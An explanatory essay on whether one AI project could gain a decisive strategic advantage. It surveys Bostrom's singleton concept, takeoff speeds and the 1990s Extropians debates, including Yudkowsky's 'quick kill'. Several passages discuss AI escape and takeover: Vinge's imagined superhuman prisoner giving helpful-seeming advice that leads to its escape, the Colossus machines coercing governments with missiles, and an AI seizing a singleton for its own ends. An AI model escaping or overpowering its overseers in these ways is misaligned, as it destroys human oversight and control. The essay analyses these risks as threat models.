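# Whether one AI project could gain a decisive lead over its rivals, and the "quick kill" debate of the 1990s

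## What would make an AI project's lead decisive?

A decisive lead in artificial intelligence (AI) would be one that no rival could close or resist. Futurists were already debating in the 1980s whether a single developer could gain such a lead, often alongside discussions of molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). In the 1990s the debate continued on the Extropians list, an email list for people who expected technology to remake human life. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the phrase "quick kill" there in 1999 for an early success in AI that would settle the outcome before other dangerous technologies arrived. The question is now a practical one, because several American companies openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most or all mental tasks. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) see some chance that the United States will develop such AI well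 before anyone else.

### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

Most of the current vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a superiority, in technology and in other respects, great enough for its holder to "achieve complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from this definition. An actor can be richer than its rivals, better armed and a year ahead in research, and still fall far short of it. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

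Patell and Guest later used a stricter definition, which also requires that the holder be able to sustain its position indefinitely. Bostrom's definition doesn't mention duration, so ten years of unchallengeable dominance would satisfy his but not theirs. It is clearer to keep Bostrom's definition and ask separately how long the advantage would last.

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says this agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. Under this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart, or even a moral code that enforces itself so widely that its followers act as one agency. A government of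 the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

A decisive strategic advantage is something an actor has, while a singleton is a condition of the world, and either can occur without the other. A singleton could grow out of treaties or shared values, with no leader. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would still have to act on it to produce a singleton. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the most direct way to do this, in which the leader shuts down every other AI programme by force and so makes its first place permanent. The leader might decline to use its advantage this way. Bostrom (2009) makes the general point in *The Future of Humanity* that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. The leader might also fail to recognise its advantage, or hesitate until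 the others catch up.

The usual historical example is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* treats it as a chance to form a singleton that the United States did not take. George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly* examines why the United States did not protect its monopoly by threats or preventive war; Blackwell, in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, reports that Quester examined every hypothesis. One participant in an online discussion, *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, guesses that killing millions of people outside self-defence was politically unacceptable, and infers that whether an advantage is decisive depends on its holder's values. That seems right, because an advantage that can only be used by destroying cities is worth little to a government unwilling to destroy them.

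Readers disagreed about whether the United States had a decisive strategic advantage to decline, in comments on *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 summary of Bostrom's chapter. One thought that a few bombs, with more following quickly while the Soviet Union was off balance, could have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities might only have led it to send its army across the rest of Europe. Either way, the United States had sole possession of the most important weapon of its time for four years, and no singleton formed.

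### Four meanings of being ahead

People who say a developer is "ahead" may mean that its rivals are some time behind it, that its systems are more capable, that it dominates the market, or that it has power over its rivals.

Lag is the time a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now. Suppose that in January a company called Alder has a system that can design a working drug, and its competitor Birch has one in July. Birch's lag is six months. Because lag is measured in time, a leader can use some of it for other work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who wanted the United States to hold a lead large enough to "cash in" parts of it on safety work. If Alder stops for four months to test its system and Birch does not slow down, Alder's lead shrinks to two months.

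The capability gap is the difference between what the leader and the follower can do at the same moment. It depends on both the lag and the speed of progress. One measure of a system's capability is the length of the longest job it can finish reliably. If that length doubles every six months, Alder's six-month head start lets it do jobs twice as long as Birch can. If it doubles every month, the same head start lets Alder do jobs sixty-four times as long. With a lag of L and a doubling time of D, the leader's longest job is 2 to the power L/D times as long as the follower's.

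Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a ladder of numbered capability levels. They think advocates of racing picture some level at which AI lets its owner dominate everyone on the level just below, and they doubt that such a level exists. A project with very advanced AI might dominate a rival that has today's AI but not one that is only slightly behind. The leader might then need to be at level 30, say, while its competitors were at level 15. If there is a level that gives domination over the one just below, reaching it a week early could be enough. But if the lead has to span many levels, being a short time ahead is decisive only when progress is extremely fast.

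A company can dominate the market for AI without having the best model. A third company, Cedar, might have a model a year behind Alder's but run it inside the software that most offices already use. Cedar could then collect most of the revenue while Alder had the better AI. In an interview in Homeland Security News Wire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman suggests that market share and model quality could become even less closely linked. He compares the best models to ever-faster cars, where the difference between 100 and 500 miles an hour matters to racing drivers but to almost nobody else. He also notes that AI companies' valuations and capital spending look like bets on a market where one winner takes most of the business. Such a bet could make investors a lot of money without giving the company any power over a foreign army.

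That leaves power over rivals, meaning the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not. A state whose AI is years ahead of its neighbour's could still lack this power. If it ordered the neighbour to close its data centres, a neighbour with nuclear missiles on submarines could refuse. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, call nuclear deterrence a key check on the ability of even technologically very powerful states to impose their preferences.

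Large gaps in power have failed to give the stronger side control in other cases too. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, lists the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, as well as North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age tools and have violently repelled attempts at contact. The island is a weak example, since no industrial country has wanted anything there badly enough to lose lives over it, and Mateusz concedes much of this. The wars are better evidence, because they show that a stronger power can fail to get the government it wants in a weaker country, at least without greater losses than it will accept.

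Arguments about AI races often shift from one meaning of "lead" to another without saying so. *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay in *Situational Awareness* that makes Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead, moves straight from leading on superintelligence to "complete dominance" over those who lack it. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues instead that winning the race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit without a "theory of victory", an account of how the capability would lead to the outcome its owner wants.

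### Who the leader might be

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that, in the extreme case, almost all global power could end up with a single country, a single company or even one person. Grace's summary of Bostrom distinguishes the people who work on a project from the people who control it. For example, a small team might build a system that a president commands. Grace also notes that if a company sells its AI to thousands of buyers, all the copies together might outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because the copies serve different owners.

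A firm would start furthest from a decisive lead. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest section of Grace's post, estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A project with a hundred billion would need a hundredfold rise, which is less implausible but still large. A reader objected that a firm need not outproduce everybody if it can gain control of some well-chosen part of the world, such as its armies. Christiano thought it more likely that force would be used against the firm, and that if it came to dominate the economy, many of its assets would be confiscated. A firm would therefore have to overcome its own government before it could dominate the world.

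A state already has soldiers, police and taxes, so it has less to do than a firm to turn capability into control. But its rivals are other states, which can react before the lead is complete. Patell and Guest worry that governments which fear an American decisive advantage might start a preventive war, even if no such advantage is technically possible. They also show that the line between firm and state can be blurred. A government can buy technology it does not build, and foreigners may assume a closer link between the two than exists. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program made by a Google subsidiary, as an extension of American state power.

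The leader could also be a coalition. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed an "entente" of democracies that would seek a clear advantage together. A coalition can pool its resources and leaves fewer strong rivals outside, but its members have to agree on what the advantage is for, and they can defect. One of Grace's readers observed that a country leaving a shared nuclear project must still build reactors and find fissile material, whereas a country leaving a shared AI project might need only some stolen thumb drives.

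Finally, the leader might be the AI system itself, acting for its own ends. It would begin without territory or legal standing. But if it did gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom, in Grace's account, thinks it would be more likely than a group of people to form a singleton, partly because of its attitude to risk. A human government would probably refuse a bet with even odds of world hegemony or destruction, but a machine with no aversion to risk might take it.

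An AI can therefore become powerful without giving its developer a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very rapid AI development makes loss of control more likely, and in that event no human holds the advantage, however far ahead the project was. Mateusz writes that an AI might be able to wreck or take over civilisation and still be useless as a reliable way for one state to coerce another.

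### Takeoff, self-improvement and the chain of claims

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. Writers call it "hard" or "fast" if abrupt and "soft" or "slow" if gradual. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, illustrates a hard takeoff with a fictional android, Tóngzhì, which works with its makers through repeated cycles of redesign until it approaches superintelligence.

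Those cycles are a case of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI better. For Mateusz, the important moment comes when AI replaces human intelligence as the main driver of AI progress. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that forthcoming models could automate AI research. Self-improvement and hard takeoff often appear together, but neither requires the other. Self-improvement could be slow if each round were harder than the last, and a single discovery by human researchers could cause an abrupt takeoff.

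With these terms in hand, the case for a decisive lead comes down to a chain of four claims:

1. One project is ahead of all the others.
2. Its capability gap widens, or at least lasts long enough to be of use.
3. Rivals cannot copy its advances or stop it.
4. The project, or whoever controls it, can turn capability into control.

All four conditions have to hold. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be about 24 percent. These figures are only illustrative, and the conditions affect one another. For example, a hard takeoff would widen the gap and give rivals less time to steal the leader's work or sabotage its data centres.

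Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed, and Bostrom's argument depends on how the lag between projects compares with the length of the takeoff. Christiano is sceptical, but agrees that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he sees little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies, which usually spread before a small group can do much with them. Grace notes that people who doubt that one project will dictate the future often doubt an earlier premise, that a project could overtake the whole world in less than a month.

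Speed alone would not guarantee a decisive lead, since a very fast project could still have its model stolen or face a nuclear-armed opponent that refuses to yield. The sections below start with the early writers who first connected the steps in the argument, then examine each step in turn.

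## What did futurists say about a decisive first mover before 1999?

The argument for a decisive first mover began with the idea that machines could rapidly improve themselves. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human being at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is an intellectual task, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He was comparing machines with people, and said little about competition between laboratories. If one laboratory were a month ahead of another, its machine would be far more capable than its rival's while the explosion lasted. But if progress levelled off, the second laboratory would reach the same level a month later, unless the first had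 stopped it by then.

In D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, the United States hands control of its nuclear missiles to a computer, Colossus, which soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian. The two machines link up and fire missiles to force both governments to obey. The result is a singleton, even though the American and Soviet machines are nearly level and nobody has a decisive lead. The machines' power comes from weapons that people gave them.

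### Drexler's assembler breakthrough

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler explained how one country could leave the others behind, which neither Good nor Jones had done. He argued that the first state to build a molecular machine he called an assembler could arm itself before its rivals had time to respond.

Drexler started with the ribosome, the part of a living cell that makes proteins. It follows instructions copied from DNA and links small molecules in the order they specify. Drexler took this as proof that a molecule-sized machine can follow a program and build complicated things. He expected engineers to use the cell's machinery at first to make proteins that would serve as motors and bearings, then build from these a tiny robot arm that could handle single molecules. In 1986 biochemists could not predict how a long natural protein would fold, which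 looked like a serious obstacle. Drexler replied that engineers could design proteins to fold predictably without first solving that problem.

The arms would lead to assemblers, which could put atoms into almost any arrangement that physics allows, including another assembler. Much of the speed would come from this copying. In Drexler's example, each machine copies itself every thousand seconds, so the number of machines doubles thirty-six times in ten hours, and one machine becomes more than 68 billion. In under two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, if they had not run out of raw materials long before.

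A rival that started ten hours later would have one machine when the leader had 68 billion. The ratio would stay the same while both kept doubling, then shrink once the leader ran short of materials. So the lead would be enormous but possibly brief, and much would depend on how the leader used it in the first few days.

A state with billions of assemblers would still need designs for them to build. Drexler's answer was design-ahead, in which engineers could use known physics and computer models to design weapons and other products years before anyone could make them. Production could then start as soon as the tools arrived. Automated engineering would speed up the remaining design work, and Drexler expected AI systems to take over much of it, running on hardware perhaps a million times faster than the brain. At that speed, ten seconds of machine time would equal nearly four months of continuous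 human thought, or about a year of eight-hour days.

Drexler concluded that the state which made the assembler breakthrough could create a decisive military force with unprecedented speed, if not literally overnight.

Design-ahead looks like the most doubtful step. Anyone who knows the physics and has a good computer can do it, so a follower might have weapons designed too, and then the leader's only advantage would be its head start. The leader's designs would also have to work the first time, or it would have to test and repair them, which takes time even if the designer thinks very quickly. Design-ahead also helps defenders. Bostrom (1997) explains in *Predictions from Philosophy?* that Drexler valued it partly because it lets people foresee a danger and work out countermeasures in time.

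In his foreword to Drexler's book, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky compared long-range forecasting to building a tall and slender tower of reasoning. He thought Drexler had made his tower sturdier by giving each important argument several supports. Minsky himself described much slower change than the scenario of a new army built in a few days. He wrote that once people could stack atoms, fifty years might bring more change than all the time since the near-medieval world.

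Drexler did not want anyone to use the advantage for conquest. He hoped that a responsible "leading force" would develop the technology first and use its lead to buy time. It would keep the first assemblers in sealed laboratories, release only limited versions, and build "active shields", automated defences that would attack dangerous self-copying machines somewhat as an immune system attacks germs. He preferred this to suppressing the technology because he thought that a country which suppressed it at home would leave the breakthrough to somebody else, and that suppressing it everywhere by force would require taking over the world.

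For this plan to work, the leader must be far enough ahead to spend time on defence while others work on weapons, and other countries must trust it with a system that can destroy hostile machines wherever they appear. Drexler warned that governments could be part of the danger, because a state with assemblers and advanced AI would no longer need most of its people as workers and could discard them.

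*Unbounding the Future*, which Drexler wrote with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit in 1991, changed the emphasis more than the argument. It is a popular book, largely about what nanotechnology could do for medicine, industry and the environment, and its discussion of abuse leans more towards international cooperation than towards one country's lead. But cooperation would not remove the military option Drexler described in 1986, because a country that broke away with working assemblers could still try to arm itself very quickly.

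The older book influenced this debate for longer. Bostrom still cited it in 2005 when arguing that a decisive lead could produce a singleton.

### Vinge on competition, Hanson on copied workers

Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this transition the singularity. According to the encyclopedia entry *technological singularity*, his use of the idea dates to 1983, when he compared it to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole.

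Vinge expected the change to be fast because computers could simulate the results of a new design much faster than people can imagine them. People already do this thousands of times faster than natural selection, which tests designs through the survival or death of animals. He thought the resulting changes might happen almost instantly by human standards.

Vinge also thought restraint was hopeless. He argued that work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. In his view, each advance in automation gives its owner such an economic or military advantage that a country that forbids it only lets someone else have it first. He therefore called the singularity an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and the possibilities of technology. But he thought people had some choice about how it would begin, because small events can set off very large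 ones.

Vinge's argument explains why nobody would drop out of the race, but not why the leader would stay ahead. If the incentives are as strong as he supposed, the leader should have plenty of determined competitors close behind. Vinge also told readers to watch for ideas spreading ever faster as an early symptom, and this would make it harder for a leader to keep its advances to itself.

He also did not think that the people who built a superhuman machine could count on keeping control of it. He asked readers to imagine being locked up by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over what felt like a few years, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that happened to lead to escape. On this view, the first project to build such a machine might then lose control of it.

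The Extropians mailing list was already running when Vinge gave his paper, but little of what its members wrote on this subject between 1991 and 1995 is publicly available. The magazine *Extropy* is a better record. In 1994 it printed "If Uploads Come First", by the economist Robin Hanson, which considers who would gain in terms of wages and property.

An upload is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and work like them. Hanson asked what would happen if engineers learned to make uploads before anyone understood intelligence well enough to write it from scratch. Uploads can be copied. If a good programmer earns $100,000 a year and a copy of her costs $10,000 a year to run, employers will keep making copies until competition among the copies drives the wage down to about $10,000. The same happens in every job uploads can do, so the number of workers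 grows very rapidly and wages fall towards the cost of running an upload.

The gains in this economy go mainly to people who own things that the copied workers need, such as computers, energy and land. People who live on their wages lose heavily, while even a modest shareholder might do well out of very rapid growth. The first few people to be scanned could have copies in a great many jobs, and the result could be extreme inequality. But the laboratory that made the first upload would still have to buy computers from others, sell to customers and operate under a country's laws, and rivals would badly want to steal the upload file. In Hanson's scenario, early movers would have a great opportunity to get rich, but they would need something more, such as a way to keep everyone else from making copies, to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

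### The exchange of September 1998

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued about Vinge's singularity on the Extropians list for two weeks that September. Hanson had tried to keep the discussion to Vinge's own concept and reasons. He complained that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, so no single view got enough criticism to improve.

In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence looked achievable if technical progress continued, and the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any in the past. He considered everything else speculation. He listed hard takeoff, soft takeoff and no recognisable singularity as the main possibilities, and said that each kind of takeoff could happen in many ways. He thought AI had a high possibility of a hard takeoff, and that amplifying human intelligence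 might be slow to develop and then explosive. "Metaman", the idea that people and their technology are growing into a single global organism, would in his view probably mean a very gentle takeoff.

He then ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet. He thought a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" was most likely. His second choice was that there would be no singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of their own software. Intelligence amplification and Metaman tied for third.

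Vinge's favourite scenario seems to have been a large number of small, connected processes that together become superhuman, whereas most arguments for a decisive first mover picture a single machine or laboratory racing away from the rest. He wrote a few days later that if processes in such systems reached human power or more, weird things would happen to the notion of a persisting self. Such a takeoff could be over very quickly without any obvious single system having won. One company could still own all the processors, so Vinge's ranking leaves open whether one person or company would be in control.

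Hanson questioned the predicted speed. He wrote that two facts fit poorly with the idea that progress depends on how fast processors run. Growth sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although the only processor, the human brain, ran no faster. During the twentieth century, computers became vastly faster, but the rate of progress barely changed. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that computers might have been too weak to matter so far and could have a large effect once they passed some threshold. He thought their total power would exceed that of all human brains within a few decades and might eventually be billions of times greater. Hanson accepted this for the sake of argument, but answered that if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years. That would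 be extraordinary growth by historical standards, but he was not sure it was what Vinge meant by fast.

Finney also suggested that laboratories might produce new ideas faster than society could use them, with some people rushing ahead and others hanging back. Hanson said this was already normal. There had always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and the speed at which people could absorb changes had long limited growth. This is a serious difficulty for a would-be first mover, because a laboratory gains no power from its designs until somebody builds them.

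Yudkowsky made the closest thing to a coherent case for explosive growth that Hanson had seen. In his argument, human researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. If the researchers were instead programs running on those computers, the first doubling would still take two years, but they would then think twice as fast, so the next would take one year and the one after that six months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... years, which never exceeds four, so in theory computing speed would be infinite after four years.

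Hanson pointed out that this works only if the doubling time falls in proportion to the thinking that goes into the research. He noted that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time of computers, and he did not believe that hiring twice as many computer researchers the following year would halve it. Yudkowsky agreed that the series was not a plausible forecast and said he had meant it only to illustrate positive feedback. He thought the reality would be faster, because the series left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. He believed that with an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project and a computer equal to a human brain, he could produce a greater-than-human intelligence within five years, and that the singularity would follow between one hour and one year later.

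Hanson made the stronger case on this part of the argument because he gave evidence, while Yudkowsky mostly expressed confidence in his own view. But Hanson's evidence was about adding more ordinary people. It does not settle what would happen if the researchers themselves became faster or more intelligent, which was the case Yudkowsky cared about. The two men debated this again, at much greater length, in 2008.

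Damien Sullivan, another member, thought the feedback loop was already running. Engineers use today's chips to design the next ones, which help them design the ones after that, and this loop produces two-year doublings. Better tools would keep it going, but he saw no reason for it to become explosive rather than merely exponential. This matters for a lead because a constant lag gives a widening capability gap only if the doublings keep getting shorter.

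In another of the posts from Finney and colleagues, Sullivan touched on whether rivals could copy a leader. He borrowed an idea from Vinge's fiction, in which advanced civilisations sell goods that others cannot make even when they understand how the goods work. Sullivan thought this was already true of Western countries, whose companies depend on widespread literacy, reliable contracts and trust between strangers. A rival may therefore get the leader's design but lack what it needs to use it. However, Sullivan was describing whole societies, and the West contains many competing companies and states. His point helps explain why a group of countries might stay ahead for a long time, but it gives much less reason to think a single project within that group would.

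By the middle of the month Hanson had given up on getting a defence from Vinge. Hanson wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhuman intelligence would arrive and how fast things would change afterwards, and was unwilling to elaborate on them. He said much the same about Drexler, who had written extensively on nanotechnology and privately held dramatic views about its timing but, as far as Hanson knew, had never defended them in public. This is a little unfair to Drexler, since *Engines of Creation* gives reasons why change would be abrupt once assemblers existed, but the book has no defended estimate of the dates and rates involved. The gap mattered because other people were relying on Drexler's judgement. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky said that he had only an amateur's grasp of nanotechnology and accepted the existence of very fast machinery on Drexler's assurance.

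### Bostrom's single dominant power

The last of the selected posts is a joke by Mitchell Porter. He claimed to have discovered what would really happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. One of his findings was that "Nick Bostrom's 'singleton thesis' is correct".

Readers of the list had seen that thesis less than two weeks before. In a message of 8 September, Bostrom (1998) defined a singleton as a power with no external competition, constrained only by physical nature and its own standards. The singleton thesis was that a permanent singleton would form before very long. He was correcting Yudkowsky, who had taken the idea to imply a world without competition. Bostrom wrote that a singleton could allow as much internal competition as it liked, even a tooth-and-claw struggle. This early definition sounds more like an actor that has beaten everyone else than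 like the world order of his 2005 version.

In his 1997 philosophy paper, Bostrom suggested that the future might contain "tracks", courses of development that a civilisation is unlikely to leave once it has started on them. He illustrated this with a story he called somewhat ludicrous, in which every civilisation like ours produces one of two religions, with roughly equal probability. The religion's followers are so zealous and well organised that they come to dominate their culture. They then use drugs and brain implants to keep believers and win converts. This works better the more converts they have, and soon leads to "total domination on earth".

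The story shows how a small early difference could decide everything afterwards. It is less relevant to a race, because each civilisation gets only one of the two religions, so A never has to overcome a B that started a month later. Elsewhere in the paper Bostrom described a case in which the first mover loses to a latecomer with much better technology. A civilisation sends self-copying machines to colonise space, but a superhuman AI that appears later designs faster ships, overtakes the machines and destroys them.

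He also thought that whichever came first, superhuman AI or advanced nanotechnology, would probably lead quickly to the other. People on the list kept discussing the two together. The AI could work out how to build the nanotechnology, and the nanotechnology could build a copy of a human brain that ran far faster than the original. If he was right, a project that was ahead in AI would not have to win a separate race for Drexler's assemblers.

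In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom estimated when computers would match the computing power of a human brain, which he put at between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. The higher figure comes from multiplying 10^11 neurons by about 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10^12. With computer speed doubling every twelve to eighteen months, the best machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for machines of their own with that much power, which gives some idea of how large a lead money could buy.

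The United States government had ordered a computer twice as fast as the record holder, for $94 million. Bostrom took the price as a sign that even massive extra spending would increase computing power only modestly in the short term. At the rates he was using, everyone else could get the same doubling by waiting twelve to eighteen months. If hardware is the bottleneck and power rises in line with spending, a project with ten times its rival's budget has a head start of roughly three to five years. That is a long time in an ordinary industry, and it could be decisive during an intelligence explosion. But a rival that found a more efficient program could cancel this hardware lead.

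In a message of 22 November, Bostrom (1998) was still looking for a really good definition of a singleton. He said that a singleton might contain many independent minds and that the concept had more to do with global efficiency. He contrasted it with the scenario in a paper by Hanson, in which competing colonists rush through space and burn up resources that they could have shared. The hypothesis did not specify what a singleton would be efficient at. Its goal might even be to let humans and their successors live as they pleased, without coercion.

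Bostrom then asked why anyone should care what happens after the singularity. He reported Yudkowsky's view that the singularity could take care of itself. Bostrom himself thought that several futures might be possible, and that human choices made before the final moments could determine which one came about. Six weeks later, in his "quick kill" post, Yudkowsky discussed one such choice, whether to speed up AI development.

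## What was the "quick kill", and how did the Extropians argue about it?

In January 1999, Bryan Moss asked members of the Extropians list to predict how the next few major technologies would turn out. Yudkowsky (1999), then nineteen, replied on 5 January in *Major Technologies* that he expected a "major storm" within fifteen years unless somebody managed a "quick kill" in AI. The danger he most wanted to beat was nanotechnology. No earlier use of "quick kill" has come to light, but the idea is a little older. In a message from the last quarter of 1998, another member, Billy Brown, quoted Yudkowsky's main reason for haste, which was "to beat the nanotechnologists".

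### Why Yudkowsky wanted a quick kill

Yudkowsky worried about nanotechnology because it could arrive at any time and he expected its first uses to be entirely destructive. He thought researchers at Zyvex, a company founded to build assemblers, or at the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had helped set up, would naively publish what they had learned. Someone would then reduce the Earth to "grey goo", a mass of machines that make copies of themselves out of whatever they touch.

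His alternative was a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can recursively improve itself. He hoped to build one through an open-source project on the scale of Linux, the operating system that volunteers around the world write and anyone may copy. He called a quick kill of this kind humanity's primary hope of survival.

Yudkowsky thought the AI had to come before nanotechnology because there would be too little time to finish it afterwards. Assemblers could make computers powerful enough to run a seed AI, but he expected the seed AIs that existed by then to be too crude to improve themselves all the way. Versions designed for unlimited computing power would need months of debugging, and he thought someone would destroy the world in that time.

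The same post also uses "kill" to mean human extinction. In its closing summary, Yudkowsky listed the "most probable kill" as grey goo, or a nuclear war provoked by the threat of nanotechnology. He thought everything would be over "one way or the other" by about 2025, and by 2040 at the latest.

The original quick kill was a race against a different technology, not against other laboratories. The project was to be open like Linux, so any competitor could have downloaded the code. Yudkowsky was counting on the finished AI to be powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe. If he was right, the AI itself would have had the decisive advantage, and its developers would have had only the influence they had built into it.

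Brown (1999) answered that evening. He assured Yudkowsky that the people at Foresight did not take grey goo lightly. He also thought that a nuclear war with the weapons of the time could at worst set industry back to its pre-Second World War level for a couple of decades. Such a war would kill a huge number of people, but he thought the survivors would still reach the singularity. He then asked where he could sign up for the AI project.

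About an hour later, Yudkowsky wrote that Drexler's active shields were "a pipe dream". They might stop assemblers that malfunctioned, but they would always fail against "red goo", machines that someone had built as weapons. He thought nanotechnology was worse than nuclear weapons because a country could develop it with less visible warning, it was better suited to a first strike, and its owner had more to gain from using it. He concluded that deterrence would fail, and that a nuclear power that felt threatened might attack before its rival was ready. To sign up, Brown would have to wait a few years while Yudkowsky gathered resources.

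Yudkowsky did not expect the plan to succeed. In a March message, which a member posting as den Otter quoted, he gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance. He thought the most realistic date for a seed AI that would surpass human beings was 2020, but he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. Even his most optimistic date for the AI, 2006, was three years after his earliest date for the war. Den Otter concluded that people would need a space vehicle to get out of harm's way.

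### A lead of a few weeks

On the morning of 6 January, Brown raised the possibility that one country could gain a decisive military lead. He thought the outcome would depend on when engineers learned to automate their own work. If software could design machines well before anyone built an assembler, the first country to put nanotechnology to military use would instantly become the world's dominant power. Its lead would probably be a few weeks, which he considered long enough to leave the next country hopelessly outmatched. If automated engineering and primitive nanotechnology arrived together, governments would have time to adjust. He also thought the countries most likely to be first were not interested in suicide or world conquest.

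Anders Sandberg (1999), a Swedish neuroscientist, asked what assumptions this prediction rested on. Brown replied within two hours that he did not think it the most likely scenario, because automated engineering was progressing slowly and the first assembler would probably arrive before anyone could do much with it. But he said that could change in a few years, and engineers would then have a large library of designs ready when the first assembler arrived. They could also use the assembler to make ordinary military hardware without much redesign. Brown expected battlefield robots to be easier to program than assemblers, so a shortage of soldiers would not hold the leader back.

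The leader would spend its first few days building factories, then start making supercomputers and weapons. The supercomputers would run engineering AIs to speed up its research, and the weapons would guard its borders. At the construction rates Drexler had estimated, the leader would need a few weeks to build more than all the conventional resources that existed before. A rival that built an assembler at that point would follow the same growth curve, but well behind, and could catch up only if it had much better AI.

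As in Drexler's scenario, the head start is brief, so the leader has to use it to stop the rival's programme. If the leader only guards its borders, the rival will soon have assemblers and new weapons too. Brown himself doubted that the leader would act decisively, given the attitudes then common among scientists. He thought a very short arms race and a war were more likely, with perhaps only some soldiers and leaders on the winning side surviving.

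### The four scenarios of 8 January

Two days later, Brown posted a survey of what might happen over the next century. Its four scenarios differ mainly in the order in which the technologies arrive.

| Scenario | What has to be true | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI Transcendence | People can build a sentient AI that keeps raising its own intelligence, and they do so before they can raise human intelligence by much. | The AI becomes a "Power", a being far beyond people, and decides humanity's fate. |
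| 2. Nanotech Doomsday | Automated engineering is much easier than nanotechnology and arrives well before it. Computers fast enough to design advanced nanotechnology exist years before the first general-purpose assembler. | The first nanotechnology overturns society at once. Chaos and war probably follow, perhaps with no survivors. |
| 3. Hard Takeoff to Singularity | Automated engineering and nanotechnology are about equally hard and develop together. The fast computers again come years before the assembler. | Nearly every technology starts to improve as fast as computers do, and the first Powers appear within ten years. |
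| 4. Soft Takeoff to Singularity | Automated engineering is harder than nanotechnology, or nanotechnology arrives before fast computers. | Nanotechnology takes decades to mature. |

Brown thought the hard takeoff was the most likely outcome, followed by AI transcendence. He added that if grey goo were really easy to make, AI transcendence would be the only way to avoid being eaten by it. This is Yudkowsky's case for the quick kill, although Brown doubted its premise. He also suggested that if sentient AI were very easy to build, a population of AIs might develop together as computers improved, in which case no single AI would decide everything.

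Yudkowsky replied an hour later that he would reverse the outcomes of the doomsday and the hard takeoff. If nanotechnology developed gradually alongside automated engineering, countries would compete and fight wars with "half-baked weapons". If it arrived all at once in a mature form, the winner could take over the world easily, and could even evacuate the planet in an emergency. On this view, a bigger lead is safer because nobody could fight the leader. But he thought nanotechnology would start out primitive, so he did not expect the safer outcome.

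Brown largely conceded. He described a "danger zone" of speeds at which technology changes too fast for institutions to adapt but too slowly for the inventor to solve every problem alone. Governments in this zone would probably panic and misuse nanotechnology. If change were slower, society could adapt, and if it were faster, the leading power would advance so quickly that nobody else could threaten it. Brown considered adding a scenario for very fast advances but thought it very unlikely, since engineering that was so easy to automate should make a seed AI feasible too. The world would then probably be back in the first scenario, with an AI in charge.

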